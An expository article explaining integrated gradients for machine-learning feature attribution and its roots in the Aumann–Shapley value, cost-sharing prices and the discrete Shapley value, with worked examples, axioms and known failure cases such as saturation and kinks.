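# Integrated gradients, the Aumann–Shapley value and the discrete Shapley value

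## Attribution, baselines and the Shapley value

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's output by dividing it among the model's inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, but its formula is that of the older Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs, which came from the theory of games with infinitely many small players. That rule extends the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among a finite number of players. Researchers also apply Shapley's original, discrete value directly to models, and it often gives different attributions from integrated gradients for the same prediction.

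### The attribution problem

A model can be treated as a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers, called features, and returns one number, called the score. The features might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or a loan applicant's income, debts and age. In the loan example, the score might be the estimated chance that the applicant repays. An attribution explains the score of an input $x$ relative to that of a reference input $x'$, called the baseline. It is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature, that divides up the change in score, $f(x) - f(x')$.

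For a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$, the change is easy to divide. Feature $i$ gets $\beta_i (x_i - x'_i)$, and the shares add up to the whole change. Dividing the change is harder when features interact. If the score is the product $x_1 x_2$ and both features start at zero, raising both increases the score, but raising either one alone leaves it at zero. The two features produce the change jointly, and the function doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

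Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justify the use of a baseline by appealing to the way people assign blame. Blaming a cause involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the absence of the cause. They recommend a baseline input on which the model's prediction is neutral, and for object recognition they use an all-black image.

Choosing a baseline is harder outside images. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give an example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, applied to a man with an all-zeros baseline. If "male" is coded as 0, gender gets an attribution of 0. If "male" is coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to keep its predictions the same, gender gets −10. The all-zeros baseline represents a man under the first coding and a woman under the second, so the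 two attributions are based on different comparisons. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) argues that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can change the attributions fundamentally.

This dependence on the baseline can be useful. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of an applicant whom a model has refused a loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age receives no attribution, and the explanation includes only features the applicant could change.

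### The Shapley value

A finite cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of $N$. A subset $S$ is called a coalition, and its worth $v(S)$ is what its members can obtain by working together without the other players. Chen and colleagues suggest thinking of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. If the company knows the profit for every possible set of employees, how much of the profit when everyone turns up should it credit to each employee?

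Shapley's answer starts from the marginal contribution, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is the extra worth that player $i$ brings on joining coalition $S$. This depends on who is already in the coalition. For example, a second cashier adds little to a shop with one till. If the players enter a room one at a time, in random order, and each is credited with their marginal contribution on entry, then a player's Shapley value is their average credit over all $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ possible orders of the $n$ players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

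*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) gives the example of a parliament of 100 seats, where a bill needs 51 votes. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 otherwise. When the big party enters first or second, the coalition is still short of a majority. When it enters fifth or sixth, at least four small parties have already joined, with at least 52 votes, so the big party adds nothing. It gives the coalition a majority only when it enters third or fourth, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The small parties split the other 2/3 equally, so each gets 2/15.

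Grouping the orders by who comes before player $i$ turns the average into a formula:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

The value's standing rests largely on a theorem. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the worth has all four of these properties:

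- Completeness: the shares add up to the worth of the full set of players.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: the shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each game.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.

(Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, counted three axioms, because one of them did the work of both completeness and dummy. Game theorists usually call completeness "efficiency".)

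*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the proof of uniqueness. It starts with a game worth 1 if everyone in some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are dummies and get nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give each a share of $1/|T|$. Every game in which the empty coalition is worth zero is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity fixes its shares too.

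That argument relies heavily on linearity, the axiom with the weakest claim to fairness. Serrano regards it as a mathematical convenience that keeps the calculation simple. In 1985, however, the economist Peyton Young derived the same value without the linearity or dummy axioms, by requiring instead that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions.

### From a model to a game

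To apply the Shapley value to a model, which takes a list of numbers, we first have to turn it into a game $v$, which takes a set of players. If the features are the players, we have to decide what the model returns when a feature is "absent", since most models cannot run with an input missing.

The baseline supplies one answer. Set the features in $S$ to their actual values, leave the rest at their baseline values, and run the model:

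$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

With three features, for example, $v(\{1,3\})$ is $f(x_1, x'_2, x_3)$. The full set of features gives $f(x)$ and the empty set gives $f(x')$, so the Shapley values of this game add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as an attribution should. Subtracting the constant $f(x')$ from every $v(S)$ makes the empty coalition worth zero, as the theorem requires, and changes no marginal contribution. These Shapley values are the baseline Shapley value, called the Shapley–Shubik method in the cost-sharing literature.

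There are other ways to define a missing feature. One common choice replaces $v(S)$ with a conditional expectation, the model's average output over all data points that match $x$ on the features in $S$. Another draws the missing values at random from the data, regardless of the features present, which amounts to averaging baseline Shapley values over many baselines.

These choices can produce very different explanations. Sundararajan and Najmi take a model that computes the square of one feature and ignores a second. At the input they examine, both features equal 5, a value that almost never occurs in the data, so knowing either feature is enough to identify the data point. The conditional version therefore splits the credit equally, giving about 11.25 to each feature, including the one the model ignores. The dummy axiom still holds for the game $v$ but fails for the model $f$, which is what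 the user wanted explained. They therefore object to the popular argument that Shapley values are the uniquely fair attribution, because the theorem singles out one division for each game, and one model gives rise to many games.

The baseline version of the Shapley value is the natural one to compare with integrated gradients, because both use the same function $f$, input $x$ and baseline $x'$.

### Integrated gradients

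The partial derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, written $\partial f / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and every other feature stays fixed. For $f = x_1 x_2$, the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. At the point $(2, 3)$ it equals 3, so increasing $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03. The gradient is the list of all $n$ partial derivatives at a point, and neural-network software computes it efficiently.

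A gradient at $x$ alone makes a poor attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan show this with a one-feature function that climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output has risen by 1, and the only feature there is must have caused the rise, yet the slope at 2 is zero. The rise happened earlier, on the way. Integrated gradients (IG) therefore collects the slopes along the whole way:

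$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight line between baseline and input. It is $x'$ at $\alpha = 0$ and $x$ at $\alpha = 1$, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ every feature is halfway. The partial derivative measures how sensitive the model is to feature $i$ at each point on the line, and the integral averages this sensitivity. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input. A feature's attribution is therefore its average sensitivity times its change, which for a linear model is again $\beta_i (x_i - x'_i)$. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which equals the change in the model's output.

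The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, provided $f$ is reasonably smooth (kinks like those in neural networks are fine). As $\alpha$ grows, all the features move at once, and the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of $n$ terms, each a partial derivative times the distance that feature moves. Integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change, and IG integrates each term separately to get that feature's attribution. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan report that 20 to 300 evaluations are enough.

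### Edges and diagonal

Both methods can be pictured using a box with $x'$ at one corner, $x$ at the opposite corner, and one dimension for each feature that changes. With two such features the box is a rectangle, and with $n$ it has $2^n$ corners. At each corner, every feature takes either its actual value or its baseline value. The baseline Shapley game runs the model on exactly these corner inputs.

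Switching the features one at a time traces a route from $x'$ to $x$ along the edges of the box. Only one feature changes along each edge, and it is credited with the whole change in output there. There are $n!$ such routes, one for each order, and the Shapley value averages the credit over all of them. IG uses a single route, the diagonal through the interior, along which all features change together in proportion. The Shapley value therefore depends only on the outputs at the corners of the box, while IG uses points in the interior and no corners except $x'$ and $x$.

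A finer grid connects the Shapley value to IG. Following Sundararajan and Najmi, we can divide each feature's change from baseline to input into $m$ equal steps and treat each step as a separate player. The routes then run along a grid inside the box. At $m = 1$ the grid consists of the box's edges, and the result is the ordinary Shapley value. As $m$ grows, a random route through the grid stays closer to the diagonal, and for smooth functions the attributions approach those of IG. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) builds an attribution method on this construction, with the fineness of the grid as a setting.

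Now take $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(2, 3)$. The output goes from 0 to 6. The box is a rectangle with two routes along its edges:

| Route | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0) \to (2,0) \to (2,3)$ | 0 | 6 |
| $(0,0) \to (0,3) \to (2,3)$ | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 3 |

Whichever feature moves second collects everything, and each moves second half the time. For IG, the points on the diagonal are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ there, and the one with respect to $x_2$ is $2\alpha$:

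$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 3$$

Both methods attribute 3 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$. With the baseline at $(2, 0)$ instead, both attribute 0 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ has the same value in the baseline and the input.

The match does not depend on these particular numbers, because the two methods agree on every multilinear function (a sum of products in which each variable appears to at most the first power). They can differ on other functions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the diagonal $x_1$ is always the smaller feature, so the output follows $x_1$ alone, and IG gives it the entire change of 1. Along the edges the output stays at 0 until the second feature moves, whichever that is, so the Shapley value gives each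 feature 1/2. They wrote that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

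## From games with a continuum of players to integrated gradients

The straight line in the IG formula comes from a theorem that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. The theorem is about games with so many small players that no single player makes a visible difference, although large groups do. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) gives as examples the "ocean" of minor stockholders in a corporation and the consumers in a competitive market.

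### Games in which no single player matters

A non-atomic game has a continuum of players, which we can picture as the points of a line segment. A coalition is a set of these points, and $v(S)$ is again the worth of coalition $S$. A measure $\mu$ gives each coalition a weight, and the weights of coalitions with no members in common add up. The measure is non-atomic if any coalition with positive weight can be split into two coalitions that each have positive weight. A single player then has zero weight, just as a single point has zero length.

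Much of the theory deals with games in which a coalition's worth depends only on a few such weights:

$$v(S) = f\bigl(\mu_1(S), \dots, \mu_n(S)\bigr), \qquad f(0, \dots, 0) = 0$$

Suppose a large population supplies a firm with labour and savings. Then $\mu_1(S)$ could be the labour that group $S$ supplies, $\mu_2(S)$ its savings, and $f$ the output the firm can produce with them. The output doesn't depend on which people supply the labour.

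Shapley's axioms still make sense for a continuum of players, but his recipe of averaging over all $n!$ orders has no direct meaning there. Aumann and Shapley defined a value as a rule that assigns a payoff to every coalition and meets four conditions, where the payoffs of disjoint coalitions add up. Linearity and efficiency (completeness) carry over from the finite value. Symmetry means that if the players swap names, their payoffs swap with them. Positivity replaces the dummy axiom and requires that no coalition gets a negative payoff if extra members never lower a coalition's worth.

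No rule meets these conditions on all non-atomic games, so mathematicians look for classes of games on which exactly one rule does. The best-known class, pNA, contains the powers of non-atomic probability measures, such as $\mu(S)^2$, along with weighted sums of these powers and the limits of those sums. Every game of the form above belongs to pNA if $f$ is continuously differentiable, meaning that its slopes exist and change without jumps.

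The proof that pNA has only one value starts with games that depend on a single measure, $v(S) = f(\mu(S))$, where the whole population has weight 1. Any reshuffling of the players that preserves $\mu$ leaves the game unchanged, so by symmetry it must also leave the payoffs unchanged. Only multiples of $\mu$ are unchanged by every such reshuffling. Efficiency requires the payoffs to total $f(1)$, so coalition $S$ gets $f(1)\,\mu(S)$. Linearity extends the result to sums of such games, and positivity makes the rule continuous, which extends it to their limits.

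### The diagonal formula

For a continuously differentiable $f$, Aumann and Shapley found an explicit formula for this unique value. Writing $I$ for the whole population, it is

$$\varphi v(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i(S) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(t\mu_1(I), \dots, t\mu_n(I)\bigr)\, dt$$

The derivatives are taken along the straight line from zero to the totals $(\mu_1(I), \dots, \mu_n(I))$, which game theorists call the diagonal. We get IG by treating each feature as a separate crowd of players. Crowd $i$ has total weight $x_i$ under $\mu_i$ and no weight under the other measures. Its payoff is then $x_i$ times the average of $\partial f/\partial x_i$ along the line from 0 to $x$, which is feature $i$'s IG attribution with a baseline of zero.

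The four axioms don't include a line, but we can see where it comes from by replacing the continuum with 10,000 players of equal weight. Each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others, which produces a random order, as in the finite Shapley value. At time 1/2, about half of the players have arrived, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If no player supplies much of the labour or much of the savings, about half of each has arrived too. In general, Neyman shows that the weight present at time $t$ averages a fraction $t$ of the total, and that its variance shrinks to zero as the largest individual weight does.

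The players who have arrived by time $t$ are therefore almost a perfect sample of the population, so their combined weights lie close to the diagonal. The next player to arrive changes the output by roughly the slope at that point times the player's own small weights. Because the arrival time is uniform between 0 and 1, the player's expected contribution is the average slope along the diagonal times those weights. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes the formula as the law of large numbers in this setting.

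The same reasoning also gives a result about finite games, which Neyman derives from proofs published in 1966 and 1980. If $f$ is continuously differentiable and every player's weight is small enough, each player's Shapley value differs from the diagonal integral by at most a small fraction of that player's weight.

Two games that agree on every coalition that is nearly a perfect sample of the players have the same Aumann–Shapley value, however much they differ on lopsided coalitions. For IG, we could therefore change a model arbitrarily away from the line between baseline and input, including at every corner of the box except $x'$ and $x$, without changing any attribution. Changes at the corners can alter the baseline Shapley value, which depends only on the model's outputs there.

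The formula can fail when $f$ has a kink on the diagonal. Aumann and Shapley's example is a game defined as the minimum of three measures, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. If we approximate this game by finite games with more and more players, the Shapley values need not converge to a single limit. Jean-François Mertens repaired the formula in 1988 by averaging the slopes over small random displacements from the diagonal. Hart explains that normally distributed displacements do not produce a value, and that the symmetry axiom leads instead to the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. IG does not include this repair. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the whole line lies on the kink, and the software must pick a slope by convention.

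### From payoffs to prices

Four years after the book, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), three researchers at Cornell University, used the theory to set telephone charges. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, they considered an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and has to recover the cost from many small users. The rates had to be fair and cover the whole bill. The researchers treated the problem as a non-atomic game, took its value as the solution, and worked through an actual case.

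In this kind of problem, the players are tiny units of service, such as seconds of calling time. The total weight $\mu_i(I)$ becomes $q_i$, the quantity of service $i$ that all users demand together, and $f$ becomes the cost function $C$. Every unit of the same service gets the same payoff, which is its price:

$$p_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(t q_1, \dots, t q_n)\, dt$$

This is the extra cost of one more unit of service $i$, averaged as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels. A user pays the price of each service times the amount used, and the payments add up to the total cost.

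Charging the marginal cost at the final quantity would not generally recover the full cost. Suppose $q$ units of a single service cost $10\sqrt{q}$, so that 100 units cost 100. The last unit adds only about 0.5, and at that price users would pay 50 in total. The Aumann–Shapley price is 1, the average cost. With a single service it always equals the average cost, and the formula extends this idea to services that share costs.

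In 1982 Billera and Heath, and also Mirman and Tauman, derived these prices from axioms about costs, without referring to a continuum of players. *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* describes their axioms as adaptations of those for non-atomic games. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, restate the result that only the Aumann–Shapley method satisfies additivity (linearity for plain sums), dummy, scale invariance and proportionality together. Scale invariance means that changing units, say from minutes to hours, does not affect anyone's cost share. Proportionality means that if the cost depends only on the sum of the demands, the cost shares are proportional to the demands.

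An example shows how much these axioms determine. Take the cost function $x_1^2 x_2$, with a demand of 1 for each good. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

$$6x_1^2x_2 + 2(x_1+x_2)^3 + 6x_1^3 = (2x_1+x_2)^3 + x_2^3$$

On the right, $(2x_1+x_2)^3$ equals 27. If we measure good 1 in half-units, its demand is 2 and the cost depends only on the sum of the two demands, so good 1 pays two thirds, or 18. It pays nothing towards $x_2^3$. On the left, good 1 pays 8, half of $2(x_1+x_2)^3$, and the full 6 for $6x_1^3$. By additivity, good 1 must pay the same total on both sides, so it pays $18 - 8 - 6 = 4$ of the 6 that $6x_1^2x_2$ costs. Its share of $x_1^2x_2$ is therefore 2/3, and good 2's is 1/3. The Shapley–Shubik method splits this cost equally, because the cost stays at zero until both goods are present. The two methods differ here because Shapley–Shubik fails proportionality, though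 it satisfies the other three axioms.

### From zero to any two points

Cost sharing starts from zero demand. Sun and Sundararajan generalized the problem to a function whose inputs change from one set of values to another, and asked how much of the resulting change in its output is due to each input. They also allowed the function to decrease as its inputs rise, so attributions can be negative.

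Their first example is a firm that imports a good and spends the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the corresponding slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, far more than the actual rise. Multiplying each change by its average slope along the straight line between the two quarters gives about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

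Sun and Sundararajan reject the approach of solving a separate cost-sharing problem for each quarter and subtracting the results, because it is equivalent to following a path from the old values down to zero and back up to the new ones. For example, suppose the inputs to $x_1x_2$ move from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$. The cost shares are 1/2 each at the start and 1 each at the end, so subtraction attributes 1/2 to $x_1$, even though $x_1$ never changed. Integrating along the direct line between the two points attributes nothing to $x_1$.

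The functions in the 2011 paper were known formulas, such as an advertiser's spending as clicks times cost per click. In 2017 Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the same integral to trained neural networks and called it integrated gradients. The mathematics needed little change, since the formula requires only the gradient at points on the line. The ideas correspond as follows:

| Non-atomic game | Cost sharing | Attribution |
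|---|---|---|
| A player | A tiny unit of demand | A tiny step in one feature |
| Total weight $\mu_i(I)$ | Quantity demanded $q_i$ | Change in the feature, $x_i - x'_i$ |
| Worth of a coalition | Cost of meeting some of the demand | Output at a point between $x'$ and $x$ |
| Payoff per unit of weight | Price | Average sensitivity along the line |
| Efficiency | Prices cover the cost | Completeness |

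### Splitting each feature into steps

The tiny steps in the first row of the table are the limit of the earlier grid, whose players are the $m$ steps of each feature. For $f = x_1^2x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, we can calculate each feature's total Shapley value on that grid exactly.

A step by feature 2 adds $1/m$ to $x_2$. If feature 1 has already taken $k$ steps, then $x_1 = k/m$ and the output rises by $(k/m)^2/m$. In a random order, a given step of feature 2 is equally likely to fall into any of the $m+1$ gaps before, between and after the steps of feature 1. So $k$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $m$, and the average of $k^2$ is $m(2m+1)/6$. Feature 2 takes $m$ steps, so its total is

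$$m \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{m^2} \cdot \frac{m(2m+1)}{6} = \frac{2m+1}{6m} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6m}$$

The output rises by 1 altogether, so feature 1 gets $2/3 - 1/(6m)$:

| Steps per feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 50 | 0.663 | 0.337 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 1/3 |

IG gives the limiting values directly. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, which equals $2\alpha^2$ on the diagonal and averages 2/3 there. If we treat the $m$ steps of feature 1 as separate features, each running from 0 to $1/m$, each receives $2/(3m)$, so the total is still 2/3.

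Sun and Sundararajan had already remarked on this limit in 2011, and Belahcen and Mussard state and prove a version of it for their method, Aumann-SHAP. They first separate the total change into interaction terms. The term for a group $u$ of features is the part of the change that appears only when all of them move. Let $r_u(t)$ be the size of this term when each feature $i$ in the group has covered a fraction $t_i$ of its way from baseline to input. Their theorem assumes that the group has at least two features and that $r_u$ is continuously differentiable on the whole cube of fractions. As the smallest number of steps for any feature in the group grows without limit, feature $i$'s share of the term approaches

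$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r_u}{\partial t_i}(\tau, \dots, \tau)\, d\tau$$

Adding these limits over all the groups that contain feature $i$, together with its effect when it moves alone, gives its IG attribution.

The proof makes the earlier argument about crowds precise. A step by feature $i$ changes the term by the slope at a nearby point times the length of the step. Once a fraction $t$ of all the steps is complete, each feature has probably completed close to a fraction $t$ of its own. For a feature with $m$ steps, the probability of ever deviating from this by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With 1,000 steps and a deviation of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%. The grid points therefore approach the diagonal, and because the slopes are continuous, their average approaches the integral. The theorem is a special case of the older result on finite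 games, with steps as the small players. The newer contribution is the division by interaction term and a way to compute it. For a group of $k$ features with $m$ steps each, the computation grows as $k(m+1)^k$, whereas evaluating every set of steps would take about $2^{km}$ evaluations.

Belahcen and Mussard test convergence on $x_1x_2^2 + x_3$, which contains the same interaction with the features swapped. They report shares of 0.333 and 0.667 at 50 steps. The exact formula gives 0.337 and 0.663, so the method is close to the limit but has not reached it. They call the limit the "ground truth" and the ordinary Shapley split biased. This is circular, because their ground truth is the diagonal integral itself.

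The choice can matter in practice. In a model of heart disease, the ordinary Shapley value assigns cholesterol +0.0034 of its interaction with maximum heart rate and a measurement from an exercise test, while Aumann-SHAP assigns it −0.0044. The two methods ranked the features differently in 17 of 138 cases from a German credit dataset. The heart model is a set of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, so the limit theorem does not cover it. The finite grid still works because it needs only the model's outputs, not gradients.

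### Splitting and merging features

In the calculation above, the number of steps that feature 2 takes cancels out, so splitting feature 1 alone is enough to change the Shapley values. Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's income, which a lender used to record as one number and now records as two equal parts, salary and bonus. The model adds the two parts and otherwise works as before, so every applicant gets the same score. But the Shapley value of income rises from 1/2 to 7/12, and that of feature 2 falls from 1/2 to 5/12. IG gives 2/3 and 1/3 either way.

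The same is true of any smooth model that depends on several features only through their sum. Its derivative with respect to each feature equals its derivative with respect to the sum, and the changes in the features add up to the change in the sum. The features' attributions therefore add up to the attribution the sum would get as a single feature, even when the features are unequal.

Economists care about this property because people can exploit its absence. In an example from Bahel and Trudeau (2013), *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, a customer who demands two units pays 4, but would pay only 10/3 (5/3 twice) by posing as two customers with one unit each. They add that splitting should not change the other customers' shares either, or one customer could pay another to split. They report Yves Sprumont's 2005 theorem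 that the discrete Aumann–Shapley rule is the only additive method satisfying dummy that is immune to splitting and merging. Under this rule every unit demanded is a player, and each customer pays for their own units, so it makes no difference how many names the units are under. The rule is no longer unique when costs also depend on which customers cooperate in production, a setting where Bahel and Trudeau find infinitely many immune methods.

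For model explanations, this argument is stronger when the list of features is arbitrary. The number of pixels in a photograph depends on the camera, and it would be odd if the credit given to the sky did too. An applicant's age and debts are more natural units, and people are unlikely to split them to change an explanation.

IG's invariance is also limited to features that the model adds together. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks from search pages and from other websites. The price of a search click doubles from 1 dollar to 2, while the number of clicks stays at 100. The price of a website click doubles from 1 cent to 2, while the number of clicks rises from 100 to 10,000. Spending rises by 299 dollars, and the Aumann–Shapley method attributes 150.50 dollars of this to prices if the two kinds of click are kept separate. If the analyst merges them into an average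 price and a total number of clicks, the average price falls, because cheap clicks now dominate. The method then attributes about −2,397 dollars to price and +2,696 to clicks. Sun and Sundararajan prefer to calculate the attributions for each kind of click first and then add them up.

### Attribution in very large populations

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the formula to populations closer to Aumann and Shapley's original crowds. It looks for the members of a population who contribute most to a collective outcome, such as a surge of interest in a topic. The method is meant for simulations in which language models play the people, but the main test uses data on 1,671,587 real, active users of the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. For each user, the researchers record the numbers of followers, posts on a topic and replies received, all on a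 logarithmic scale. One of their indicators, called heat, is $\log(1 + m_a m_b m_c)$, where $m_a$, $m_b$ and $m_c$ are the population averages of these three log-scaled numbers. They compute IG with a baseline of zero and add up each user's three attributions.

This takes about 9 milliseconds for a million users, while estimating Shapley values from 1,000 random samples takes around 15 minutes on the same computer. For heat, the integral has an exact solution, which the researchers use to check the numerical approximation that other indicators require. With 10,000 users, the relative error is 0.4% when they evaluate the gradient at 5 points on the line, 0.011% at 30 points and 0.00011% at 300, so the error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of points.

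These figures measure the accuracy of the integral for a fixed population, not how quickly Shapley values approach IG as the population grows. The best support for that convergence is the theorem on finite games. Heat is a smooth function of three averages, so if no user accounts for much of any of them, the Shapley values must be close to the diagonal integral. In three populations simulated with language models, the method also ranked the agents in the same order as sampled Shapley values wherever the researchers could compute both.

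On one of the five topics, the 90% of users with the fewest followers account for 76.4% of the heat. In panels of 100 users drawn from the most visible accounts, which the researchers take to be typical of small studies, users from that group account for only 52%. Most of the difference comes from who is in the panel. Even with a linear indicator, for which IG and the Shapley value agree, the biased panels raise the share of the top 1% by about 20 percentage points.

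## The case for integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from axioms because they could not find an experiment they trusted to evaluate attributions. One common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score falls. But the score may fall only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But a network can make good use of the surroundings. In a photograph of a butterfly, for example, IG also highlights the leaf. A bad result on such tests may be due to the model, the attribution method or the altered data, and the test cannot show which. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore listed properties that any attribution should have and looked for a method that has them.

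### Saturation

For a linear model, practitioners multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what drives a prediction. The natural counterpart for a network is the gradient times the feature's value. It fails on the earlier one-feature example, in which the output rises by 1 between 0 and 2 but the slope at 2 is zero. As a small network, the function is

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

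ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output levels off at $x = 1$, which researchers call saturation.

Saturation can also make gradients rank features in the wrong order. Suppose the network adds $0.1x_2$ to this function of $x_1$, and both features go from 0 to 2. The gradient times the input gives 0 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$, although $x_1$ raised the output by 1. IG gives them 1 and 0.2. Real classifiers saturate too, because a label's probability can hardly rise once it reaches 99.9%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that plain gradients highlighted irrelevant pixels in a photograph of a fireboat.

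They turned this failure into an axiom called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two methods for highlighting pixels, also violate it, because they discard negative signals as they work backwards through a network. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

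With $x_1$ fixed at 3, the output falls steadily from 2 to 0 as $x_2$ goes from 0 to 2. Both methods still attribute zero to $x_2$ for every input.

### Completeness

Completeness matters most when people use the score as a number, not just to pick the most likely label. If a model sets insurance premiums, for example, a complete attribution accounts for every dollar of the difference between a customer's premium and the baseline premium.

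The chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus turn the earlier sketch of why IG is complete into a proof. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at a point on the line. As $\alpha$ grows, feature $i$ moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

The integral of the left side from 0 to 1 is $g(1) - g(0)$, the change in output from baseline to input. Each term on the right integrates to one feature's IG attribution, so the attributions add up to that change.

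The same proof works for a curved path $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$, where feature $i$ changes at the varying rate $\gamma_i'(\alpha)$. Every path method is therefore complete, as is the baseline Shapley value. Completeness rules out the plain gradient but gives no reason to prefer the straight line over other paths.

### Kinks

The chain rule requires $f$ to be differentiable, but a ReLU network has kinks where it is not. Sundararajan and colleagues stated the result for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set with zero volume in the input space. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that these conditions do not guarantee the result.

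One of their counterexamples is Cantor's staircase, a function of one variable that rises continuously from 0 to 1. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. The flat stretches have a total length of $1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + \dots = 1$, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Its integral is therefore zero, and IG would attribute zero to a feature that raised the output by 1.

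Unlike the Cantor staircase, their other example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, is common in real networks. Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. The kink in $\max(x_1, x_2)$ lies on the line $x_1 = x_2$, which has no area, so the function is differentiable almost everywhere in the plane. But IG's whole path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies on the kink, as it did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and neither partial derivative exists there.

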